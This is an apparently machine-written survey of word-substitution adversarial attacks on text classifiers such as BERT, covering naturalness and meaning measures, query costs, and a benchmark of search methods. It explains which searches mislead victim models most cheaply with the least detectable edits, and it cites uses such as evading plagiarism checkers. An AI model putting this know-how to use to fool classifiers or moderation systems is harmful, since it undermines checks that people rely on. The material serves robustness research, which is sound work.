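# Quality of adversarial text examples: naturalness, preserved meaning and the cost of generation

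## Adversarial sentences and the measures of their quality and cost

A text classifier is a model that labels a piece of writing, for example a film review as positive or negative. An adversarial example is an altered input that the model gets wrong even though the correct label, to a human reader, has not changed. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a very short example. A sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, labelled the review "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When "Spotless" replaced "Perfect", the classifier labelled the review negative with 100% confidence.

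A program found that word. Researchers call such a program an attack, and the classifier it targets the victim model. The attack usually cannot see inside the victim model. It submits candidate sentences, reads the labels and confidence scores, and keeps the changes that lower the correct label's score. Each run of the victim model on a candidate is one query.

The attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs for which the attack finds a sentence that misleads the victim model. Many papers instead report the victim's accuracy before and after the attack, from which the success rate can be calculated. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy on IMDB film reviews from 90.9% to 11.4%, so the attack succeeded on (90.9 − 11.4) / 90.9, or about 87%, of the reviews the classifier had originally labelled correctly.

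An attack can easily reach a high success rate if nothing else counts, because replacing a whole review with a hostile one will flip the label. It is harder to flip the label with a sentence that readers still understand as before. The aims have stayed much the same since the first such attacks. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) lists two: the model should misclassify the examples, and the examples should be as similar to the original text as possible.

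### Why a change to text is always visible

The idea of adversarial examples developed in image recognition, where an attack can change many pixels slightly and leave a picture that looks the same to a person. In text, "all changes are perceptible", as Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) write in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. There is no word halfway between "film" and "films", and a reader who compares two versions can always find the difference. The usual mathematics of image attacks, which computes the direction in which to nudge each pixel, also fails for text because a nudged word is generally not a word.

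The size of an edit is also a poor guide to how much it changes a sentence's meaning. In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) imagine a model that identifies gender from a sentence. Changing "she" to "he" removes one letter and flips the model's output, but the attack is worthless because the correct answer changes too.

Readers can notice an edit and still agree about the label. Alzantot and colleagues gave 20 volunteers 100 altered film reviews, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original sentiment. The volunteers also compared altered reviews with their originals on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and the average was 2.23. Alzantot and colleagues call this difference small, but it is not far from the middle of the scale. Requiring a change to be small is therefore not enough for text, although it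 is for images, so researchers have had to specify other requirements.

### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues built TextAttack, a software library of 16 published attacks, by splitting each attack into the same four parts: a goal, a set of substitutions, a set of constraints and a search method.

An attack on a classifier usually succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. When there are only two labels, these goals are the same.

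Substitutions supply the candidate words. TextFooler, the attack behind the "Spotless" example, proposes up to 50 near-synonyms for each word except stop words such as "by" and "the". That leaves three words to change in "Perfect performance by the actor", each with at most 51 options including the word itself, so this five-word review has up to 51³ − 1 = 132,650 altered versions. Constraints, which are tests that a candidate must pass, reduce this number, and the versions that remain form the search space. The search space grows very fast with length. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) allowed only a handful of close neighbours per word and still reported a median of 10³¹ versions of an IMDB review. No attack can try them all, so the search method selects which candidates to query.

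Each source of substitutes has its own faults, which Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, set out in a survey:

- A synonym list such as WordNet, a large database of English words, gives no help in picking the right sense of a word, so the replacements often read strangely.
- Word embeddings represent words as points in space and put words from similar contexts close together. The neighbours of "fast" then include "slow". Most attacks that use embeddings therefore take "counter-fitted" ones, in which an extra processing step has pulled synonyms together and pushed antonyms apart.
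- A masked language model predicts a hidden word from the words around it. Its suggestions fit the context well, but they take longer to compute, and nothing ties them to the meaning of the word they replace.

Splitting attacks into components helps in interpreting the literature. Roth and colleagues point out that many attacks differ in only one component. If a new attack changes both its search and its constraints, either change may explain a higher success rate.

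### The four requirements

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), largely the same team that wrote TextAttack, name four requirements for what the constraints should achieve. They illustrate these with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Requirement | What it asks | A version that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved meaning | The text still means the same | "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" |
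| Grammar | The change adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" |
| Overlap | Few characters differ from the original | The same line with "compare" garbled and "5umm3r's" for "summer's" |
| No suspicion | Readers do not suspect an alteration | "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" |

The last version is good English and keeps the meaning. It fails because nobody expects "gonna" next to "thee".

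Real attacks produce the same kinds of failures. TextFooler changed "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick", and "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction".

Not every attacker needs all four. Someone trying to get a plagiarised paper past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, but someone uploading a pirated PDF does not need to avoid suspicion, because the people downloading it know it has been tampered with and do not mind. What counts as suspicious also depends on the setting. A sentence that would pass in a young child's homework may stand out in an academic paper.

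### Validity and naturalness

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) argue that an attack on any system with human readers must produce text that is both valid and natural. Text is valid if readers give it the same label as the original, and natural if they take it for ordinary human writing. For example, a hateful message fails if readers no longer find it hateful, and a phishing email in awkward English makes its targets suspicious.

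A sentence can be valid without being natural, and the reverse is also possible. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives an example of each. From the restaurant review "Our server was great and we had perfect service", TextFooler produced "Our server was tremendous and we assumed faultless services." The sentence is valid because the customer is still clearly happy, but hardly anyone would write it. In the other example, a masked language model replaces the last word of "the food was good" with "bad". The result is natural but invalid, because a classifier should change its label when the meaning is reversed.

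Validity also differs slightly from preserved meaning. "Perfect performance by the director" would still count as a positive review, though it praises somebody else. The opposite case is rarer. Morris and colleagues describe a task of classifying text as Modern or Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

The wording of the question affects what readers report. In the same paper, Morris and colleagues object to asking how "similar" two texts are, because readers may call them similar when only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. They instead ask readers to rate from 1 to 5 whether the change preserved the meaning, and suggest requiring an average of at least 4. To measure suspicion, they mix real and altered texts and have readers guess which is which. If the altered texts were perfectly natural, the guesses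 would be right half the time.

### Automatic measures of quality

People cannot judge each of several thousand candidates while an attack runs, so researchers use automatic measures to constrain the search and to score the results afterwards. Each of these measures misses some kinds of flaws.

#### Share of words changed

This is the number of altered words divided by the length of the text. For the "Spotless" review it is 1/5, or 20%. "The food was bad" scores 1/4, or 25%, while the clumsy restaurant review scores 4/9, or 44%. Lower is supposed to be better, so the invalid sentence scores better than the valid one. Attacks that insert or delete words need a further counting rule. In *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) count an insertion as one change. When their attack, CLARE, merges two words into one, they count one change if either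 word survives and two if neither does.

#### Cosine similarity of sentence embeddings

A sentence encoder turns a whole text into a list of numbers, a vector. If $u$ and $v$ are the vectors of the original and the altered text, their similarity is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The papers on TextFooler, BAE, BERT-Attack and CLARE all use Google's Universal Sentence Encoder for this.

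Garg and Ramakrishnan's experiments show that this score can rise while human ratings fall. One version of their attack, BAE, only replaces words, and another both replaces and inserts them. Against BERT, the insertions raised the average similarity on all four sentiment datasets, for instance from 0.871 to 0.917 on short film reviews. But when three annotators judged each text, their agreement with the original label fell from 84.3% to 79.3% on one dataset once the attack could insert words, and their rating of naturalness fell from 3.91 to 3.71 out of 5 on another. The samples were small, with 100 texts per dataset. Inserting a word leaves all the original words in place, which raises the encoder's similarity score even when the new word spoils the sentence.

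The TextFooler pseudocode in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) compares each candidate with the latest altered version of the text. A series of small changes can therefore each pass the similarity threshold, yet produce a final text that would fail it if compared with the original.

#### BERTScore

This measure, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in *BERTScore*, compares texts word by word. BERT assigns every word a vector that depends on its context. For each word $x_i$ of the original one takes the most similar word $y_j$ of the altered text, and then averages. With vectors scaled to length 1:

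$$R=\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\;x_i\cdot y_j$$

The same calculation in the other direction gives $P$, and the usual score is $2PR/(P+R)$. Paraphrases score higher with this measure than with plain word matching, but a single harmful substitution can barely lower the average. Suppose "bad" replaces "good" in "the food was good". The three unchanged words match themselves at 1.0, and "good" might match "bad" at 0.8, which is plausible because the two words occur in similar contexts. The score is then 0.95. In a 200-word review, the same swap would give 0.999.

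#### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model that reads it from left to right and assigns a probability to each next word:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

To compute perplexity, one multiplies the probabilities of the $n$ words, takes the inverse, and then takes the $n$-th root. Suppose the words of "the food was good" have the invented probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 0.0025, the inverse is 400, and the fourth root of 400 is about 4.5. If "bad", with a probability of 0.2, replaces "good", the perplexity is 4.7. If "commendable", with a probability of 0.0025, replaces it, the perplexity rises to 14.1. By this measure, the valid substitute looks about three times worse than the original, while the one that reverses the review looks almost as good.

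Perplexity measures fluency, not validity. Its values depend on the language model and the kind of text. Using a small version of GPT-2, Li and colleagues measured perplexities of 51.5 for unaltered Yelp reviews and 62.8 for unaltered news items.

#### Grammar-checker errors

Researchers commonly check grammar with LanguageTool, an open-source program with thousands of hand-written rules for English. They run it on the original and adversarial versions of a text and count the additional errors. It catches "a grates, lanky flick" but should miss "Gargantuan character interaction", which breaks no rule of grammar. Its results can also differ from readers' judgments of grammar. Dyrmishi and colleagues found errors in 17.7% of their adversarial texts with LanguageTool, but their participants reported that the attack had added errors in 40.6%.

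#### Averages over successes

All these scores can also mislead when papers use them to compare attacks, because each attack's average may cover different texts. Li and colleagues, for example, average the scores over successful adversarial examples only. When they added a perplexity filter to TextFooler, the average perplexity of its Yelp reviews fell from 163.3 to 90.0, and the success rate fell from 77.0% to 34.0%. The two perplexity averages cover different sets of reviews, so some of the improvement may reflect which texts were still easy enough to attack.

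### Measures of cost

The number of queries per text is the most common measure of cost. It is a sensible measure for an outside attacker because an online service may charge for each query, or its operators may become suspicious of a customer who sends thousands of near-identical sentences. It also doesn't depend on the attacker's hardware.

Running time measures how long a researcher actually waits, and it can lead to a different conclusion. The BERT-Attack paper by Li and colleagues gives both figures for IMDB reviews. The last column below divides one by the other.

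| Attack | Queries per review | Seconds per review | Milliseconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 454 | 16.0 | 35 |
| TextFooler | 1,134 | 42.4 | 37 |
| Genetic attack | 6,493 | 2,582 | 398 |

The genetic attack uses 14 times as many queries as BERT-Attack and takes 161 times as long. A query to the victim should take about the same time in either attack, so most of the extra time must go elsewhere, probably to constraint checking. The genetic attack runs a separate language model to filter the substitutes each time it changes a word, and none of that work counts as a query. BERT-Attack runs its masked language model once per text and does no further scoring with it for most words. Slow code could also explain part of the gap, and the query count for the genetic attack is based on only 50 reviews.

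Times from different papers are even harder to compare. Alzantot and colleagues, who invented the genetic attack, reported 43.5 seconds per successful review, about a sixtieth of the figure in the table. They attacked a different, smaller victim model, limited the reviews to 100 words and timed only the successes. Times also depend on the software. Search methods often return to the same sentence, and Morris and colleagues found that storing earlier results made the genetic attack five times faster in TextAttack.

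Neither queries nor seconds take any account of quality. A measure that does is the number of queries per valid example: total queries, failed attempts included, divided by the number of sentences that both mislead the model and keep their meaning for readers. If an attack spends $q$ queries per text on average, succeeds on a share $s$ of the texts, and a share $v$ of its successes is valid, the cost is

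$$\frac{q}{s\,v}$$

A hypothetical attack that uses 100 queries per text, succeeds on 90% of texts and produces valid examples in 20% of those successes needs about 556 queries for each valid example. Another that uses 200 queries per text, with 60% success and 80% validity, needs about 417. The second attack needs fewer queries per valid example, even though it is worse on both of the usual headline figures, success rate and queries per text.

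### The attacks

Eight attacks recur in the experiments from 2020 to 2023. Four use a fast search called word importance ranking, which ranks words by their effect on the victim model and changes them in that order. Three use population search, which evolves many altered sentences at once. The eighth, CLARE, finds the best single edit at every position and then applies these edits one at a time, from strongest to weakest.

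Jia and colleagues developed their version of the genetic attack while working on defence. They wanted to prove that a model withstands every allowed substitution, so they needed a fixed list of those substitutions. In the original attack, by contrast, each change could allow or rule out others. PWWS, by Ren and colleagues (2019), draws substitutes from an unusual second source, replacing a name with another of the same type that is frequent in texts with a different label.

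Settings vary between papers and software. Jin and colleagues give 0.7 as TextFooler's minimum similarity between a word and its substitute, but the TextAttack version uses 0.5. The CLARE thresholds below come from *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022), which adopted them from the original. The attacks generally don't change stop words, a rule the table omits.

| Attack | Source of substitutes | Search method | Main constraints |
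|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack (2018) | 8 nearest words in counter-fitted embeddings | Population search (genetic algorithm) | Maximum word distance; language model keeps the 4 best-fitting words; at most 20% of words changed in reviews |
| Faster genetic attack (2019) | As above | As above | As above, but a faster language model compares each substitute with the original word |
| TextFooler (2019) | Up to 50 nearest words in counter-fitted embeddings | Word importance ranking | Minimum word similarity; same part of speech; minimum sentence similarity |
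| PWWS (2019) | WordNet synonyms; names of the same type | Word importance ranking | None in TextAttack beyond changing each word only once |
| BAE (2020) | 50 most likely words from BERT for a masked position, to replace or insert | Word importance ranking | Same part of speech for replacements; sentence similarity of at least 0.8 |
| BERT-Attack (2020) | BERT's most likely words, with the original word left visible | Word importance ranking | Cap on words changed; antonym filter for sentiment tasks; minimum sentence similarity |
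| CLARE (2020) | A small RoBERTa model (a successor of BERT), to replace, insert or merge | Best edit at each position, strongest first | Language-model probability above 0.005; sentence similarity above 0.7 |
| Particle swarm attack (2019) | Words with the same units of meaning in HowNet, a hand-annotated knowledge base | Population search (particle swarm optimisation) | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs only; same part of speech |

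## A benchmark of search methods: how cost grows and what a longer search improves

New attacks, such as TextFooler, often introduced both a new search method and new constraints, so readers could not tell from their papers which of the two raised the success rate. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of the search method by running ten of them with identical substitutions and constraints. Their results also bear on whether an attack that makes more queries finds better sentences or only more of them.

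### The size of the search space

Suppose a sentence has $W$ words and each word has $T$ allowed substitutes. At every position the attack can keep the original word or pick one of the substitutes, which makes $T+1$ options. The choice at one position doesn't restrict the choice at another, so the options multiply to $(T+1)^W$. One of these combinations is the unchanged sentence, which leaves

$$(T+1)^W-1$$

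altered versions. For 20 words with 10 substitutes each, that is $11^{20}-1$, or about 6.7 × 10²⁰. An attacker who ran a thousand queries per second would need about 21 billion years to try them all. Doubling the sentence to 40 words roughly squares the number, to 4.5 × 10⁴¹.

Real search spaces are smaller because many words have no acceptable substitute and because sentence-level constraints rule out some combinations of individually acceptable substitutes.

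### How each search works

All the methods score a candidate as 1 minus the probability that the victim model assigns to the correct label, and they stop as soon as a candidate misleads the model. Constraints accept or reject candidates, but fluency and meaning do not affect how the search ranks the accepted ones. In this benchmark, no method may change the same word twice.

**Greedy search** tries every substitute at every position, keeps the best version, and repeats the process from that version. A round takes up to $W \times T$ queries and there are at most $W$ rounds, so Yoo and colleagues give a bound of $W^2T$. The true maximum is about half that, because each round has one fewer word left to change.

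**Beam search** keeps the best $b$ versions after each round and extends all of them, using up to $bW^2T$ model queries. Greedy search is the case $b=1$. A wider beam helps when the best first change doesn't lead to a successful attack. Suppose changing word A lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.95 to 0.70, while changing word B lowers it only to 0.75. If the best follow-up to A reaches 0.55 and the best follow-up to B reaches 0.45, only the route through B gets below 0.5 and flips the label in a two-class task. Greedy search misses this route because it discards B after the first round, while a beam of two keeps both versions.

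**Word importance ranking** settles the order of the words in advance. The common version makes one query per word, replacing the word with a marker for an unknown word and noting how far the score moves. It then goes down the list, tries the $T$ substitutes for each word, and keeps the best. That takes at most $W$ queries for the ranking and $WT$ for the substitutions. Yoo and colleagues also tested four variants:

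- Deleting each word instead of masking it.
- The PWWS ranking, which multiplies the effect of masking a word by the largest gain from any of its substitutes. It has to try every substitute once before the attack proper begins.
- A gradient ranking, which computes the influence of all words in one pass but needs access to the inside of the victim model.
- A random order, as a control.

**The genetic algorithm** keeps 60 altered sentences. Each starts with one randomly chosen word replaced by its best substitute. In every generation, the highest-scoring sentence survives, and the rest are replaced by children of parent pairs chosen with a preference for high scores. A child takes each word from either parent, then has one more random word replaced by its best substitute. With $p$ sentences and $g$ generations, the bound is $gpT$. Yoo and colleagues ran at most 20 generations.

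**Particle swarm optimisation** also keeps 60 sentences for up to 20 rounds. For each sentence, it generates every version with one more word changed and draws one at random, rather than always taking the best. It then mixes the result with the best version found so far for that sentence and with the best in the whole population. Because it considers every position each time, its bound is $gpWT$.

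For the 20-word sentence with 10 substitutes per word, and for one twice as long, the bounds come to:

| Search | Maximum queries | 20 words | 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word importance ranking | $W + WT$ | 220 | 440 |
| Greedy | $W^2T$ | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | $60 \times 20 \times T$ | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Beam, width 8 | $8W^2T$ | 32,000 | 128,000 |
| Particle swarm | $60 \times 20 \times WT$ | 240,000 | 480,000 |

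Doubling the length of a text doubles the bound on queries for ranking and quadruples it for greedy and beam search. These bounds are worst cases, and a greedy search that succeeds after five changes has run only five rounds, however long the text is. The bound for the genetic algorithm doesn't depend on length, but in the benchmark the algorithm used about ten times as many queries on long reviews as on single sentences, probably because long reviews took more generations.

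### The design of the benchmark

Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. They used 1,000 Yelp reviews (texts in this dataset average about 150 words), 500 single-sentence film reviews, and 1,000 items from SNLI, a dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They report LSTM results for the two review datasets only. With three search spaces, that makes 15 combinations:

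| Substitutes | Constraints besides the same part of speech |
|---|---|
| Nearest words in counter-fitted embeddings | Word similarity and BERTScore of at least 0.9 |
| HowNet | BERTScore of at least 0.9 |
| WordNet | Sentence-encoder similarity of at least 0.9 |

Yoo and colleagues had to repair two of the methods to make the comparison fair. The original genetic and particle swarm attacks could break the constraints when they mixed two sentences, so they checked the mixed texts too. If a mixed text failed the check in the genetic algorithm, the program retried the mixing up to 20 times, then copied one of the parent sentences if every attempt failed.

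### Success and cost on long reviews

The table gives the results for BERT on Yelp when the attacks had no query limit. Each cell shows the attack success rate and the average number of queries.

| Search | Embeddings | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9%, 61 | 72.3%, 279 | 53.9%, 118 |
| Ranking by unknown word | 33.2%, 187 | 92.3%, 344 | 55.3%, 232 |
| PWWS ranking | 35.3%, 259 | 95.1%, 1,300 | 58.2%, 395 |
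| Greedy | 39.5%, 810 | 93.2%, 3,668 | 63.2%, 1,480 |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7%, 5,546 | 95.6%, 19,810 | 67.3%, 9,674 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6%, 5,098 | 89.3%, 11,015 | 62.1%, 8,257 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2%, 20,279 | 96.6%, 62,346 | 74.9%, 28,971 |

With embedding substitutes, moving from ranking to greedy search raises the success rate by 6.3 percentage points and uses 4.3 times as many queries. Widening the beam to 8 adds another 3.2 points and multiplies the queries by a further 6.8. Particle swarm has the highest success rate, 14 points above ranking, and uses 108 times as many queries. The genetic algorithm succeeds less often than greedy search and uses six times as many queries. It had a higher success rate than the width-8 beam in only one of the 15 combinations. It does succeed more often than ranking here, which agrees with Morris and colleagues' comparison of TextFooler's search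 with the genetic algorithm under equal constraints.

Particle swarm's advantage is also unusually large here. Yoo and colleagues report that it beat the width-8 beam by an average of only 1.2 points over all 15 combinations, and most of that comes from the three with BERT on Yelp. In the other 12, the average lead is 0.4 points.

Ranking the words accounts for most of the queries in the low-query attacks. The gradient version, which ranks words without queries, had the same 33.2% success rate with 55 queries instead of 187, so ranking must have used roughly 130. The benefit of ranking depends on the search space. Compared with a random order, it raised the success rate by 3.3 points with embeddings and by 20 points with HowNet.

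These query counts cover only successful attacks. With embedding substitutes, every method failed on more than half of the reviews, and a failed search generally runs until it has no options left. When failed attacks are included, every method therefore uses more queries per success than the table shows, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate how many more.

### The search space matters more than the search

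In the table, success rates vary more with the source of substitutes than with the search method. The fast ranking search succeeds on 33.2% of reviews with embedding substitutes and on 92.3% with HowNet substitutes, using less than twice as many queries. No change of search method produces a difference close to these 59 points. A paper that introduced a new search while switching from embedding to HowNet substitutes could easily credit the search with an improvement that came from the substitutes.

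The benchmark can't separate the effect of the substitutes from that of the constraints, since both differ between the three spaces. The embedding space has an extra test of word similarity, and this test is very strict. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, counted how many substitutes survive it. In the counter-fitted embeddings the average word has 0.72 neighbours with a similarity of 0.9 or more, and the average among words with any neighbours at all is 2.63. About 27% of the vocabulary therefore has a substitute. If a 20-word sentence followed these averages, five or six of its words could change, and it would have about a thousand altered versions instead of 10²⁰. (The words of an ordinary sentence need not match the average of a vocabulary of 65,713, so this is only a rough guide.)

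With so few substitutes allowed, a more sophisticated search can improve little. Berger and colleagues tested a crude method on the short film reviews. It visits the words in random order, tries one random allowed substitute for each, and keeps it if the score improves. This succeeded on 11.5% of texts with about 5 queries, compared with 17.8% with 30 queries for ranking. They conclude that the benchmark's constraints are too strict for meaningful research on search methods. That seems right for success rates, but it applies less to the number of words changed, which differs greatly between searches even under these constraints.

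### What happens when queries run out

An outside attacker can rarely make 20,000 queries for one review, so Yoo and colleagues also plotted success against a limit on queries, up to 20,000 per text for Yelp and 3,000 for the short texts. On both review datasets, the ranking methods did well under a low limit, and greedy and beam search overtook them as the limit rose. The two population searches lagged behind. The ranking methods' early lead is to be expected, because greedy search has to try every allowed substitution in the review before it makes its first change, and by then a ranking method has often changed several words.

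At the smallest query budgets, random order and gradient ranking led because they can start changing words immediately. Ranking by masking or deletion uses queries before changing any words, but it passed random order as the budget grew. A small budget limits attacks even more when the victim model returns only a label without a confidence score. In this setting, *PivotAttack* (2026), which allows 100 queries per text, reports 9.7% success against BERT on Yelp.

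### What the extra queries do for quality

Yoo and colleagues measured quality in three ways: the share of words changed, the similarity of the sentence embeddings (here an angular version, so the values aren't comparable with cosine similarities), and the rise in perplexity according to GPT-2. They included only texts that every method had attacked successfully, which avoids comparing averages over different texts. The figures for BERT on Yelp with embedding substitutes, with the query counts repeated from above, are:

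| Search | Queries | Words changed | Similarity | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 61 | 8.18% | 0.920 | 59.1% |
| Ranking by unknown word | 187 | 6.48% | 0.930 | 43.5% |
| PWWS ranking | 259 | 4.36% | 0.942 | 27.3% |
| Greedy | 810 | 3.41% | 0.948 | 21.5% |
| Beam, width 4 | 2,857 | 3.26% | 0.949 | 20.7% |
| Genetic algorithm | 5,098 | 5.06% | 0.936 | 33.9% |
| Beam, width 8 | 5,546 | 3.20% | 0.950 | 20.1% |
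| Particle swarm | 20,279 | 6.61% | 0.929 | 47.3% |

Greedy search does half as much damage as ranking on two of the three measures. In a 150-word review, ranking would change about ten words and greedy search about five. Longer searches improve almost nothing further. A beam of 8 uses nearly seven times as many queries as greedy search but changes only a third of a word less per 150-word review. Particle swarm, which uses by far the most queries, produces slightly worse texts than plain ranking on all three measures.

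Here, PWWS achieves about three quarters of the improvement in perplexity that greedy search offers over ranking, with 72 extra queries instead of 623. Yoo and colleagues question whether PWWS is worth using, because it succeeds less often than greedy search and needs more queries than simpler rankings. Both criticisms are fair, but they leave out quality. PWWS needs few extra queries only when the search space is small. With HowNet, it has many more substitutes to try before it starts, and needs 1,300 queries against 344 for ranking.

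Better searches seem to raise perplexity less mainly because they change fewer words. Dividing the rise in perplexity by the share of words changed gives a rise of 6.7% per 1% of words changed for ranking, 6.3% for greedy search, 6.3% for the width-8 beam and 7.2% for particle swarm. Each changed word therefore does about the same harm whichever search picked it, which makes sense because the score doesn't measure fluency. The harm per word varies more between search spaces. The same division for greedy search gives 9.0% with HowNet and 10.5% with WordNet, although these averages cover different reviews.

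The division also helps explain particle swarm's poor result. Greedy search makes the most damaging change it can find at each step, so it needs few changes. Particle swarm makes random changes and copies others from other members of the population. Some of these do little to mislead the victim model, and the method doesn't remove them after the attack succeeds.

The same pattern appears in other results on Yelp. Against the LSTM, again with embedding substitutes, perplexity rose by 42.4% with ranking, 28.9% with greedy search, 28.7% with the width-8 beam and 47.3% with particle swarm. Against BERT with WordNet substitutes, it rose by 92.1% with ranking, 49.9% with greedy search, 46.4% with the beam and 111.0% with particle swarm.

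### Short texts

On short texts the trade-off between cost and quality nearly disappears. These are the results for BERT with embedding substitutes:

| Search | Film reviews: success, queries | Rise in perplexity | SNLI: success, queries | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by unknown word | 17.8%, 28 | 42.3% | 19.3%, 22 | 42.8% |
| Greedy | 20.6%, 35 | 31.8% | 19.8%, 7 | 37.8% |
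| Beam, width 8 | 21.8%, 175 | 31.4% | 20.1%, 18 | 37.8% |
| Particle swarm | 21.8%, 2,413 | 39.0% | 20.1%, 1,248 | 38.6% |

Greedy search needs only seven more queries than ranking on the film reviews, and on SNLI it needs a third as many. Ranking uses one query per word before it changes anything, even for words that turn out to have no substitutes. When a sentence allows only a few substitutions, trying them all takes fewer queries. Greedy search is then better on every measure, so there is no reason to use ranking to attack such texts under these constraints.

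A larger search space again forces a trade-off between the number of queries and the success rate. With HowNet substitutes on the film reviews, greedy search needed 214 queries, compared with 58 for ranking, but it succeeded on 78.6% of texts, compared with 53.6%.

Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and ranking for longer ones. If the number of queries doesn't matter, they recommend either beam search or particle swarm for long texts. The quality figures are a reason to avoid particle swarm there, unless the attacker cares only about the success rate. For long texts where quality matters, plain greedy search looks like the best compromise, because it gives nearly all of the quality of a wide beam with about a seventh of the queries.

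### Weaknesses of the quality comparison

The benchmark shows that greedy search changes fewer words and produces text with lower perplexity under GPT-2. It doesn't show whether readers would notice the difference, because no person read any of these sentences for the benchmark. Similarity and perplexity scores both miss changes that reverse the meaning, and a text with five changed words can easily be less valid than one with ten.

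Restricting the quality table to texts that every method solved makes the comparison fair, but it selects easy texts. The random order succeeded on 29.9% of the Yelp reviews with embedding substitutes, so the table can cover at most that share. It omits the reviews on which only beam search or particle swarm succeeded. Those probably needed more changes, so the slow methods' average output may well be worse than the table indicates.

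Query counts also exclude the work of checking constraints, which in this benchmark meant running a part-of-speech tagger and either BERTScore or a sentence encoder on the candidates. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) needed 8,760 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews with one version of TextFooler, and 5,988 seconds after replacing its sentence encoder with a smaller model. Slow searches examine more candidates, so counting this work would probably make them look even worse.

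Berger and colleagues' other experiment gets around the problem of easy texts. They removed all the constraints and let the attacks pick from the 50 nearest neighbours of each word in the short film reviews. Nearly every attack then succeeded on nearly every text, so the averages cover practically the same reviews:

| Search, without constraints | Success | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
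| Random picks, repeated until success | 98.7% | 16 | 37.5% |
| Ranking by unknown word | 99.6% | 154 | 16.6% |
| PWWS ranking | 99.6% | 894 | 10.0% |
| Greedy | 100% | 1,112 | 9.2% |
| Beam, width 8 | 100% | 2,504 | 8.9% |
| Particle swarm | 100% | 4,010 | 10.5% |

The methods' success rates barely differ here, but the methods that use more queries change fewer words. The share of changed words falls by about half from random picks to ranking, and by about half again from ranking to greedy search. Queries beyond that barely reduce it further, as on Yelp. The random picks replace more than a third of the words with unchecked neighbours, which is unlikely to leave a readable review.

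### BeamAttack: a wider beam or better substitutes

Zhu, Zhao and Wu (2023), in *BeamAttack*, tried to get the benefits of a beam without its quadratic cost. Their attack ranks the words first and then works down the list, as TextFooler does. At each word it tries the substitutes in up to ten partly altered sentences instead of one, and keeps the best ten for the next word. The previous round's sentences stay in the competition, so the attack can leave a word alone if changing it doesn't help. When several candidates mislead the victim, it returns the one most similar to the original. In the notation used above the cost is at most $W + bWT$, which for 20 words, 10 substitutes and a beam of 10 is 2,020 queries, half the bound for greedy search. (A different attack with the same name came close to winning a shared task on misinformation, according to *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using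 Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024).)

The second change is to the substitutes. BeamAttack takes up to 50 from word embeddings and 50 from BERT, filters them by part of speech, and requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.5, a much looser threshold than the 0.9 in Yoo and colleagues' benchmark.

Zhu and colleagues report that BeamAttack misled BERT on 97.9% of short film reviews with 650 queries. TextFooler reached 90.5% with 114, and particle swarm 92.5% with 5,125. But the rival attacks kept their own substitutes and constraints, so this comparison has exactly the flaw that the 2020 benchmark was meant to remove. Two further tests, in which Zhu and colleagues varied one ingredient at a time, are more informative. Both used BERT and the film reviews:

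| Setting | Success | Words changed | Similarity | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam of 1 | 89.0% | 15.5% | 81.3% | 101 |
| Beam of 2 | 90.6% | 15.3% | 82.0% | 150 |
| Beam of 5 | 91.6% | 15.1% | 82.8% | 313 |
| Beam of 10 | 92.6% | 15.1% | 83.1% | 516 |
| Embedding substitutes only | 89.0% | 15.3% | 81.2% | 101 |
| BERT substitutes only | 93.6% | 13.1% | 82.6% | 101 |
| Both sources | 95.3% | 11.7% | 84.9% | 140 |

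The row for embedding substitutes is almost identical to the row for a beam of 1, so the two tests seem to start from the same attack. Widening the beam to 10 takes five times as many queries, raises the success rate by 3.6 points and barely reduces the share of words changed. Adding BERT's suggestions takes 39% more queries, raises the success rate by 6.3 points and cuts the share of words changed from 15.3% to 11.7%. Most of BeamAttack's improvement over the starting attack therefore comes from its substitutes, with very little from the wider beam.

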